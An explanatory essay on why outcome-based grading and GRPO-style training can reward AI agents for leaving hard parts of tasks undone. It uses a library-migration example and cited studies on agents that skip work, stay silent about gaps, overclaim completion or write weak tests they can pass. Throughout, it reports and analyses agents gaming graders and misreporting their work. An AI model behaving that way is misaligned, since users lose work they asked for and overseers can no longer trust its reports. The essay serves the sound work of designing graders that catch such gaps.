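# Why outcome-based grading can reward AI agents for leaving work out

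## How agents' work is graded and what counts as an omission

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a folder of files. It reads the request, then repeatedly takes an action and reads what the tool returns, until it stops and writes a closing message. The trajectory is the full record of the actions, tool outputs and closing message from one attempt. The deliverable is what the agent produces for the user, such as a repaired program, a spreadsheet, a written report or an updated database entry.

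An agent's closing message may not match the work it delivered. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), a guide for engineers, describes a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Outcome-based grading scores an attempt by this kind of end result and ignores the steps that led to it. Anthropic generally recommends it because agents often find sound approaches that the test's designers did not foresee, and a grader that required particular steps would mark those attempts down.

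As a running example, suppose a software team asks an agent to move a program from an old library (a package of ready-made code that other programs call) to a new one. The program has ten modules, each a separate file of code, and all of them use the old library. Modules one to eight need only routine substitutions. Modules nine and ten are harder because they rely on a feature that works differently in the new library, and there is a real chance the agent will break them. The agent can attempt all ten modules, or convert the first eight and stop.

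### How a score changes behaviour

Developers use the same scores to compare agents and to train them. According to *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), most agent benchmarks aim for automatic grading partly because the grade can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

1. The model attempts the same task several times, which produces a group of different trajectories.
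2. A grader gives each finished attempt a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from the score of each attempt.
4. It then adjusts the model so that what it wrote in the above-average attempts becomes more likely, and what it wrote in the below-average attempts less likely.

This is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for training agents. For a group of G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the quantity in step 3 is the "advantage":

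$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

If one attempt in four passes and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Some versions also divide by the spread of scores in the group. If all four earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. An attempt therefore gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group's average for that task, even if it isn't good.

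The advantage also applies to the whole attempt. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may exchange dozens of actions and replies with its tools before any reward arrives. GRPO then gives every word the model wrote in that attempt the same credit, a limitation that *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to fix. As a result, according to *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), useful moves, mistakes and incidental choices are mixed together in one signal. If an attempt that skips module nine scores above its group's average, training makes skipping module nine more likely, along with all the good work on the other modules. Over thousands of groups, the effects on most incidental choices should cancel out, because those choices appear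 about equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring attempts, but training will still reinforce a choice that regularly goes with higher scores.

### What each kind of grader receives

Graders come in three kinds: programs, language models and people. For omissions, the important difference between them is what material each one gets.

Tests and state checks usually examine only the finished state of the files or system. In coding tasks, the grading program applies the agent's changes to the code and runs a set of pass-or-fail tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of training rewards, builds such tests from real repairs to public software and accepts a test script only if it fails on the broken program and passes on the repaired one. Outside code, state checks do the same job by reading a database, a settings file or a folder. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents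 to operate graphical interfaces, requires each check to return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a reference finished state. This fixes the score only for those two states, so the designer must still decide what score to give when eight out of ten modules are done.

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's work, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Judges differ in what they receive. Among those that Dücker and colleagues compared on investment-banking tasks, AutoRubric gets the whole trajectory but cannot open the delivered files. Archipelago gets a list of the file-system changes made during the attempt, plus the text of the changed documents. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, gets the task instruction, the agent's final message and a copy of the agent's final workspace, where it can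 open every file. These differences affect whether a judge can notice missing work, because a module that the agent never touched is visible in the workspace but does not appear in a list of changes. The web-page judge in *The Verification Horizon* gets the user's request, the source code, screenshots and a checklist that averages about 26 items.

AutoRubric does read the agent's steps, so "outcome-based" fits it loosely. But the criteria it marks still concern what the agent delivered.

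Human raters mostly see the request and the deliverable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, gave experts the request and the reference files and asked them to rank two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average, for tasks that take a professional about seven hours. Ordinary users also grade, less formally, when they tell a coding assistant that something "still doesn't work" or move on to the next request, and the Qwen Team has trained models on such replies.

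### Missing work and wrong work

An omission is required work that is missing from the result, whether or not the agent mentions it. A visible error is work that is present but wrong. For example, an agent may be asked to convert a list of modules from an old library to a new one. If it converts module nine and the program then crashes, the crash alerts the grader to a visible error. If module nine still calls the old library, there is no such signal, and the grader has to know that module nine was on the list. The detection rate is the probability that a grader notices a defect of a given kind, and it may differ between visible errors and omissions.

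The amount of activity is a poor guide to whether an agent left work out or did it wrong. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 170 silent security failures in agents' work into three groups: a necessary protection was absent (82 cases), a protection was present but insufficient (36), or the agent introduced a new fault (52). In many of the first 82 cases, the agent had renamed variables or added length checks but left the dangerous call in place. By the same rule, if an agent tidies module nine's formatting but keeps all its old library calls, the module counts as an omission. Partly finished work is harder to classify because the count depends on how finely one divides the task. A module with seven of its nine calls converted can be counted as one faulty module or as two missing calls.

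Nearly half of the failures in that study were omissions. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team classified software engineers' complaints about a coding assistant and found 8.9% omissions and 56.6% execution errors. These figures do not really conflict, and neither measures how often agents leave work out. The security study collected silent failures, which excludes much of the obviously wrong work, while the complaints cover only problems that users noticed and chose to report. *The Verification Horizon* also assigns only one reason to each complaint and puts execution errors first, so a complaint about both a bug and missing work counts as an execution error.

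A plain success rate doesn't distinguish omissions from wrong actions, because it counts both as failures. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), rewording office tasks in a formal style raised the share in which the agent took no action from 0.4% to 12.2%, which accounts for nearly all of a 12.2-point fall in accuracy. The success rate would have been the same if the agents had sent the wrong emails instead. The result is also a reason for caution about what causes omissions, since a change of wording was enough to produce them here.

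### What the agent says about the gap

Suppose modules nine and ten still use the old library when the agent stops. Its closing message can deal with this in three ways:

- **Disclosed gap:** it states plainly that modules nine and ten remain to be done.
- **Undisclosed gap:** it describes the eight conversions and leaves the other two unmentioned.
- **Overclaim:** it reports that all ten modules now use the new library.

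In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the tool records to see whether at least one distinctive line from every file had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, 774 of 1,140 runs were incomplete. The agent admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. The paper uses "omission" only for the silent cases, but here it covers all 774. Models differed in how they reported incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 runs, made a false claim in 36, and was never silent, whereas Grok 4.6 was silent in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs.

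The prompts in that experiment asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, which may have led some to make claims where they would otherwise have said nothing. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with the state of their work and finds that, for every agent, omitted information contributed most to the gap between them. An agent can also leave finished work out of its report, which is a fault only in the report. Unsupported claims vary just as much by model. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test in a simulated workplace, GPT-5.4-mini reported work as done without making any gradable change in 27.5% of the tasks it carried out, compared with 14.8% for the next worst model.

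### Gaps that have another explanation

Leaving a part out is sometimes right. If the team's notes mark module ten for deletion, converting it would waste effort, so an agent that skips it and says why has narrowed the task for good reason. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who writes about his work with AI agents in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), holds that an agent that skips a part without good reason has misbehaved even if it discloses the omission, though much less badly than one that hides it.

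Missing information can be a good reason to leave work undone. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes trials that withheld every fact the agent needed. Claude Opus stopped and reported the problem in all eight of its trials, GPT-5 in none of its eight, and the six configurations together in 17 of 46. More often the agents carried on, for example by inventing a value or recreating the missing file, so the usual result was wrong work rather than missing work. Stopping was the better choice here, and penalizing it would teach agents to guess. The trials are also evidence that agents don't always prefer leaving a gap to making a mistake.

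Refusals need to be counted separately from omissions, because an agent that declines a whole task has not left out only the hard parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five reviews that Smyth and colleagues set. All three were framed around security or risk, and the researchers judged the model on the other two.

Some agents leave work out because they run out of time, actions or room. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 518 of 660 unresolved runs ended because the 90-minute limit expired while the agent was still working, so those agents did not choose to leave anything out. The cause is less clear under other limits. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) allows 150 actions to agents that arrange care for simulated patients, but an agent can close the case earlier. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached all the required outcomes in only 38% of its runs, yet it averaged about 46 steps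 per case, which suggests that it often stopped with actions to spare. An early stop does not prove that an agent chose to skip something, since it may believe it is done. To avoid omissions caused by lack of room, Smyth and colleagues chose files that fit within every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

### The claim under examination

When a grader catches wrong work more readily than missing work, an agent can score higher by leaving a hard part out than by attempting it and failing. Training on such scores teaches agents to skip the parts they are likely to get wrong.

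In a recent Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to drop the harder parts of large tasks. He tentatively guessed that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks had "rewarded skipping parts of the task where you might have obvious/clear failures", and had also rewarded not mentioning the omissions.

The claim has two parts, an incentive to leave work out and a learned habit of doing so, and they need separate evidence. The incentive depends on the task, the grader and the agent's chance of success. Researchers can study the grader's part in it without training a model, by putting known errors and known gaps into finished work and counting how often the grader marks each one down. Testing the habit directly would mean training copies of one model against graders that differ only in how they treat missing work, then comparing how often each copy skips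 the hard modules. Either part can hold without the other. A grader may miss most gaps, but if the model hardly ever leaves one during training, there is nothing to reinforce. A model may also drop hard parts for some other reason, and Greenblatt mentions a reward for finishing early and the danger of running out of context as possible causes.

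## When skipping a part scores higher than trying it

Consider a grader that starts from full marks and takes points off for each defect it notices. A reviewer who reads through finished work looking for faults grades in roughly this way. In the running example, the agent has converted the eight easy modules and can now attempt module nine or leave it alone. Which choice scores higher depends on a few quantities:

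- p is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- d_e and d_o are the grader's detection rates for visible errors and for omissions.
- L_e and L_o are the points the grader deducts when it notices an error or an omission.
- c is the cost of the effort, in points. It is above zero if, for example, the training program takes points off for long attempts.

If the agent tries, it fails with probability 1−p, and the grader notices the failure with probability d_e. The expected loss is (1−p)·d_e·L_e, plus c. If the agent skips the module, the expected loss is d_o·L_o. Trying therefore scores higher when

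$$(1-p)\,d_e L_e + c < d_o L_o$$

which rearranges to

$$p > 1 - \frac{d_o L_o - c}{d_e L_e}$$

Suppose the grader notices 90% of errors but only 30% of omissions, deducts one point for each one it notices, and gives no penalty for effort. These rates are invented for illustration (later sections cover measured ones). Trying then scores higher on average only if the agent's chance of success is above 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 67%. An agent with a 50% chance of converting module nine correctly would lose an average of 0.45 points by trying and 0.30 by skipping. With a 60% chance, it would still score higher on average by skipping.

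| Grader | d_e | d_o | c | Trying pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most omissions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Misses most omissions, effort costs a little | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Notices both equally well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (always try) |

Effort cost matters less here than the gap between the detection rates. When the rates are equal, a cost of 0.05 raises the threshold only from 0 to about 0.06. But if the cost c is larger than d_o·L_o, the threshold goes above 1, and trying scores lower than skipping even when the agent is certain to succeed.

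Training reinforces whichever choice scores higher on average, whether or not the agent does this arithmetic or has any estimate of p.

A user may sometimes prefer a gap to a botched attempt. If a broken module nine is twice as harmful as an unconverted one, the user should want an attempt only when p, the chance of converting it correctly, is above 0.5. A grader that deducts two points for an error and one for an omission sets the same threshold if it detects both equally well. If it detects 90% of errors but only 30% of omissions, the threshold rises to 0.83. When p is between 0.5 and 0.83, the agent scores higher on average by skipping work that the user would want it to try.

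In principle, the designer could compensate by raising the penalty for omissions. If the grader detects 30% of them (d_o = 0.3), a penalty of 3 gives the same expected loss as a penalty of 1 at a detection rate of 0.9. But the designer would need a good estimate of d_o, which may vary from task to task. The score would also be noisier, since it would depend on large penalties applied to a minority of omissions.

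### A grader that pays only for verified work

The incentive changes if the grader starts from zero and adds credit for each part it has checked and found correct. Let v be the credit for module nine. Skipping earns nothing, and trying earns p·v − c on average, so trying is better whenever p·v > c. With v = 1 and c = 0.05, the agent should attempt any part with more than a 5% chance of success.

A grader that deducts points for faults gives full marks to a module it never checked, while one that awards points for verified work gives that module none. The second grader must still recognise correct work. If it sometimes credits a faulty conversion, the agent gains by producing something that only looks right. The grader's designer must also specify the parts and, separately, choose how to combine their scores into a total.

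### Why silence pays

So far the agent has skipped module nine without mentioning it. It could instead disclose the gap, and then the grader is certain to know about it. Let L_d be the deduction for a disclosed gap. Disclosure scores higher than silence only if

$$L_d < d_o L_o$$

In the example, d_o·L_o is 0.3. If the grader deducts the usual full point for a gap that the agent admits, an honest agent loses 1 point and a silent one loses 0.3 on average.

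An agent that always disclosed its gaps would have no reason to skip module nine under this grader, because it would lose a full point for skipping and at most 0.9 on average for trying. An agent therefore gains from leaving work out only if it can keep quiet about it, so training that rewards skipping will tend to reward silence as well. This fits Greenblatt's guess that training had rewarded both.

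Deducting less for disclosed gaps would make the agent more honest, but it would also lead the agent to attempt less. A penalty of 0.2 would make disclosure the better choice and raise the threshold for trying from 0.67 to 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78.

Experiments on question answering show this trade-off. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer or an explicit admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training on it, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, when it had the option. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, though overall accuracy fell slightly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the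 reward for "I don't know" directly controls the balance between accuracy and false answers. The grader could see every refusal in these experiments, so they are evidence about how much accuracy a model loses by admitting uncertainty, not about omissions that a model hides.

A designer can also raise the penalty for gaps that the agent conceals. For disclosure to score higher on average, the penalty for a concealed gap must be more than L_d/d_o. If the grader deducts 1 point for a disclosed gap and finds 30% of concealed ones, it must deduct more than about 3.3 points for each concealed gap it finds. But an agent that honestly overlooked module nine would receive the same penalty.

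### One training update

A single GRPO update shows how the incentive affects the model. Suppose eight attempts are identical except for module nine. Four try to convert it: one succeeds, and three fail in ways the grader detects. The other four skip it, and the grader detects only one of the gaps. An attempt scores 1 if the grader detects no defect and 0 otherwise.

The average score is 0.5. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the version of GRPO that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That is also 0.5 here, so each advantage is either +1 or −1.

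| What the agent did with module nine | Attempts | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried and succeeded | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Tried and failed, and the grader noticed | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Skipped it, and the grader missed the gap | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Skipped it, and the grader noticed | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The grader gave the same top score to the one attempt that finished the job and to three that didn't. The average advantage is −0.5 for the attempts that tried module nine and +0.5 for those that skipped it (−0.25 and +0.25 without dividing by the standard deviation), so the update makes skipping it more likely.

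One update changes the model only slightly. *ReMaRL* (2026) explains that GRPO divides each action's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one. GRPO limits the benefit of moving this ratio far from 1, so a strong habit would have to build up over many groups.

Suppose instead the grader had detected all four gaps. The successful attempt would score 1 and the other seven would score 0. The average advantage would be about +0.38 for trying and −0.38 for skipping, so the same eight attempts would train the model to try the part rather than skip it.

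The example doesn't account for the model getting better at the module. The successful attempt also has an advantage of +1, so training makes its way of converting the module more likely too. If the model improves fast enough, p may pass the threshold before skipping becomes common. But as skipping spreads, fewer attempts include any work on module nine, so the model has fewer chances to learn how to convert it. If all eight attempts skip the module and the grader misses every gap, all the scores are equal and that group provides no training signal towards trying.

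### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives similar incentives more formally for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of attempts and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the paper's setup, the rater sees only some of what happened, such as a log of the agent's commands, and forms a belief about the rest. The rater tends to pick the attempt that seems more valuable given that belief, and does so more reliably when the difference seems larger.

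Lang and colleagues showed that standard training then favours the agent whose work looks best to the rater, even if another agent's work is more valuable. They defined two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the agent that would really be best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the agent's work by more on average, and the work looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the agent's work by less on average, but the work is worth less. An example is an agent that wastes effort proving it did the job.

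They then proved that if the agent that looks best is not really the best, the agent that training selects must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes the same events always produce the same log.

One of their examples is very close to the module problem. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work, or skip it. By default, the installer writes to the log only when something goes wrong, so a successful installation leaves the same log as a skipped one. The agent can also install NumPy with a detailed log, but the rater finds the extra detail a nuisance.

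In this example, a successful installation adds 5 points and a failure subtracts 1. Suppose that installation works half the time and that a success with a detailed log loses 1 point because the log annoys the rater. Suppose also that a rater who sees nothing about NumPy in the log is 90% confident that it installed successfully without logging anything.

| Choice | True expected value | Expected value as the rater sees it |
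|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Install with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 |

Skipping is worth nothing, but it looks best to the rater by far because it always leaves a quiet log, which the rater trusts, and never risks an error message. This is true as long as the rater's confidence in a quiet log is above 30%. Below that, training favours producing a detailed log, which is called overjustification. Training never favours the default installation, even though it is the best choice.

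Lang and colleagues tested this on small simulated problems with an artificial rater. At a 50% success rate and 90% confidence, the trained agent skipped NumPy, and at 10% confidence it chose the detailed log. When they gave the training method a correct model of what the rater could see and believed, the agent chose the default installation in both cases. That fix is hard to apply elsewhere because designers rarely know exactly what a rater believes about unseen work.

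The example depends on a successful installation leaving the log as quiet as a skipped one. The problem is less severe when graders look inside the deliverable, because anyone who opens the file can see whether module nine was converted. The example also assumes that the rater's beliefs stay fixed. Real raters might grow suspicious of quiet logs after discovering a few skipped installations, which would lower the reward for skipping.

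### Effort moves to what the grader measures

In economics, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the worker may shift effort away from the others. They gave the example of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

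In their model of home remodelling, a contractor divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities the homeowner can't measure, such as attention to detail. The job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into those qualities, yet any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put all effort into speed. The best contract of the kind they consider is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, which works because they assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay.

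Reinforcement learning has no good equivalent of the fixed wage, since a model learns only from differences in reward. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestions carry over better: measuring the neglected task, and giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A team could give module nine to an agent as a separate task, so that the eight finished modules no longer make its absence easy to overlook.

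Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this theory to AI agents. In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among several aspects of quality, and the grader covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the grader's weights and partly on what the designer wants. They proved that the aspects the grader doesn't cover get no more effort than they should, and usually less. Under some conditions, the agent abandons them entirely.

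The more strongly the grader drives an agent's behaviour, the less effort the agent puts into aspects the grader doesn't cover. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the grader covers only one of them, and 80% of the agent's motivation comes from the grader. The uncovered aspect then has an effective weight of 0.2, against 1 for the other. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts about 4% of its effort into the uncovered aspect, when an even split would be best. Wang and Huang describe this kind of distortion as inevitable, but their conclusion assumes, among other things, that the trained agent responds to the grader in this way. Only experiments can show how strongly real agents respond.

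Limited effort, the subject of these models, explains only part of the incentive to skip. In the threshold formula, skipping can be the better choice even when effort doesn't count against the agent, because an attempt might fail where the grader will see it. An agent with unlimited time would still gain by skipping module nine.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests instead reward guessing over skipping. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than a blank. They argued that this helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence.

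The threshold formula gives the same result. On a test with a fixed list of questions, the grader notices every blank, so d_o is 1. If a blank and a detected wrong answer carry the same penalty and the grader catches 90% of wrong answers, the threshold is 1 − 1/0.9, which is below zero. The model should answer even when it is sure to be wrong, because one wrong answer in ten will pass.

The effect can change which model ranks higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini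 scores −4.8.

One proposal is to tell the model how the test treats errors. If a wrong answer loses L points, a correct one earns 1 and a blank earns 0, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above L/(1+L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With a prompt stating that there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions. So at least some of its blanks had depended on the penalty it assumed, and a sentence in the prompt was enough to change them.

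Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and are tested on whether their repairs work. An agent that submits nothing is certain to fail, so it should always try something. The incentive to skip arises in longer tasks, where the grader can overlook a gap among finished parts and has no numbered list of questions to check against. The same model could learn to bluff on short questions and to leave things out of long projects, since each habit would earn points there.

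### What the result depends on

In the threshold formula, module nine is separate from everything else. If a failed attempt could break the eight finished modules, trying would risk a larger loss in score and the threshold would rise. If the program can't run at all until module nine is converted, a test that runs the program will reveal the omission, and skipping will lose its advantage.

The formula also assumes that the grader never marks correct work as wrong. If it did so for 10% of successful conversions, the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.75, using the original numbers and ignoring effort. Such errors discourage attempts because the agent can lose points on module nine even after converting it properly. Giving some credit for a reasonable but failed attempt would lower the threshold.

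Detection rates may not stay fixed either, because the agent can influence them. In another example, Lang and colleagues described an agent that attempts a risky installation and suppresses any error messages. If an agent can make a failure as hard to detect as skipped work, it has less reason to skip and more reason to try and hide any failure. Similarly, if the grader trusts the agent's closing message, an overclaim there might make the grader less likely to notice missing work.

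Finally, the agent must be able to roughly tell hard parts from easy ones. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting each of the eight routine modules right and a 40% chance with each of the last two. Under the original grader, it would lose 1.44 points on average by trying all ten, 3 points by skipping all ten, and 0.96 points on average by skipping only the two hard ones. An agent that couldn't tell them apart would do better to try everything than to skip everything. The incentive to skip the hard parts is strongest for a model that can predict well which parts it is likely to get wrong.

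## What tests and state checks leave unexamined

The worked examples so far used invented detection rates. For automated tests and state checks, a designer can often work out the real ones by reading the grading code, because the program examines only what its author wrote a check for. In the case of module nine, a requirement becomes part of a score in four steps:

1. The team states the requirement: module nine must use the new library.
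2. Someone writes an assertion, a line of code that is either true or false of the finished work, such as "no line of module nine loads the old library".
3. When the agent stops, the grading program evaluates the assertion on the final files.
4. The program combines the results into a score, for example 1 if every assertion holds and 0 otherwise.

If no assertion covers a requirement, the agent's score is the same whether it meets, botches or ignores that requirement. An assertion can also miss an omission if it is already true before the agent starts, or if it checks the agent's closing message instead of the files. Each of these gaps gives the agent a different incentive.

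| What the grader checks about module nine | Does a broken conversion lose points? | Does a skipped conversion lose points? | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Skipping, if effort costs anything |
| The program behaves as it did before | Yes | No | Skipping, unless success is certain |
| It behaves as before and no longer loads the old library | Yes | Yes | Trying |
| The closing message reports the conversion | Only if the agent admits it | Only if the agent admits it | Claiming success |

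The incentive to skip a module is strongest when the grader checks only that the program behaves as before. An unconverted module passes that check, so d_o is 0 while d_e is close to 1, and the threshold for trying rises to 1. Even an agent with a 99% chance of success would score slightly higher on average by leaving the module alone.

### Requirements that nobody tests

Tests written for real software often miss cases. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from public software. The charting package seaborn mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of numbers, x and y. The test used only data in which x and y were missing from the same rows. One agent's repair dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the two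 lists then differed in length. The repair passed, although it did not handle rows where only one of the two numbers was missing.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* looks for such flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 longer coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. For 9.4% of all 731 tasks, the engineers most often chose inadequate test coverage as the problem, meaning that an incomplete repair could pass. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely, so some of them may also have tests that cover too little.

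*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a public project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes, or PRs) by AI agents, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR scaled the agents' results by that figure. After the adjustment, the agents' average success rate was still 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests, and roughly half of the work that passed the tests would not have been merged.

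It is hard to say how much of that gap is missing work. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, such as poor code quality, damage to other code or a failure of core functionality, and a core functionality failure could be either a bug or an unfinished repair. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write any, so the 24.2 points exclude one common omission. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

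An earlier and much smaller comparison did count missing items. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, and they had these faults:

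| Fault | Attempts that passed the tests (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Major components lacked adequate tests | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 |
| Formatting or typing problems | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 |
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four attempts ready to merge. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task across the full set. Missing documentation and inadequate tests were about as common among the 11 attempts that failed the tests, as one would expect if those tests checked for neither problem. But four attempts are too few for a reliable rate, and a model may leave out documentation simply because nobody asked for it. METR thought better prompts might close part of the gap.

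### When the agent writes the tests

Checks can cover less of a task if the agent helps write them. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model on small Python problems in two stages. The model first wrote ten test cases from a description of the problem. A second language model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The trained model then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests, minus a small penalty for long code.

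Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high training reward but scored low on a separate set of good tests. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* illustrates the pattern with a test that gives the program an empty list and expects an empty list back, which a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

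The first-stage grader could detect wrong tests but not missing ones, and training produced tests that had no errors but left a great deal out. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit a grader's inability to detect omissions. However, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training, and they thought this probably affected what it learned.

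The paper is named after its remedy, which is to train each stage only on its own reward. The model then gets no extra reward for writing an easy test that its later program passes. With the same graders, the model got a lower training reward but wrote better programs. The method would not stop the model from copying the expected outputs into its program in the second stage, because doing so requires no preparation in the first.

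Fu reports something similar from training large coding agents. The agents reasoned about which tests the grader would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones and stopped as soon as those passed. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt found that agents favoured narrow tests they were confident of passing and were reluctant to test a program end to end. Neither he nor Fu says how often this happened.

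### Checks that pass before the work begins

One of Greenblatt's cases closely resembles the library migration. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on one job while another is waiting. The plan also included testing and ways to interrupt the program. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed.

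The agent's report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old functions, and it again did only part of the job and didn't mention the rest. He suspected that the tests were part of the cause. They called the old functions, so finishing the job meant editing the tests or making them fail, and he guessed that training had penalized both. This is one person's experience with one model, but whatever the agent's reasons, the tests could not have detected the omission.

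Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench Verified runs two sets of tests on each repair. The Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the original program and pass on a correctly repaired one, so they detect whether the agent did the work. The Pass-to-Pass tests pass on both versions and detect whether the agent broke anything. Greenblatt's program had only tests of the second type. Many migrations will also have only these, because a migration is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

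State checks have the same weakness when the correct final state matches the starting state. τ-bench tests customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and update a database. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund on a ticket that may be non-refundable. The agent should look up the booking, find that the rules forbid a refund and refuse. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed and requires no particular words in the reply.

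Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that did nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks, which are the shares of each set that are impossible by design. On the airline tasks it beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. If a developer trained an agent on this reward, an agent that skipped the lookup on an impossible task would still pass, while one that tried to help and wrongly issued a refund would fail.

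These figures are for the original τ-bench. A successor, τ²-bench, adds "dual control", in which the simulated user can also act on the system. That change alone would not stop an idle agent from passing a task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database, so the do-nothing agent is worth running on τ²-bench too.

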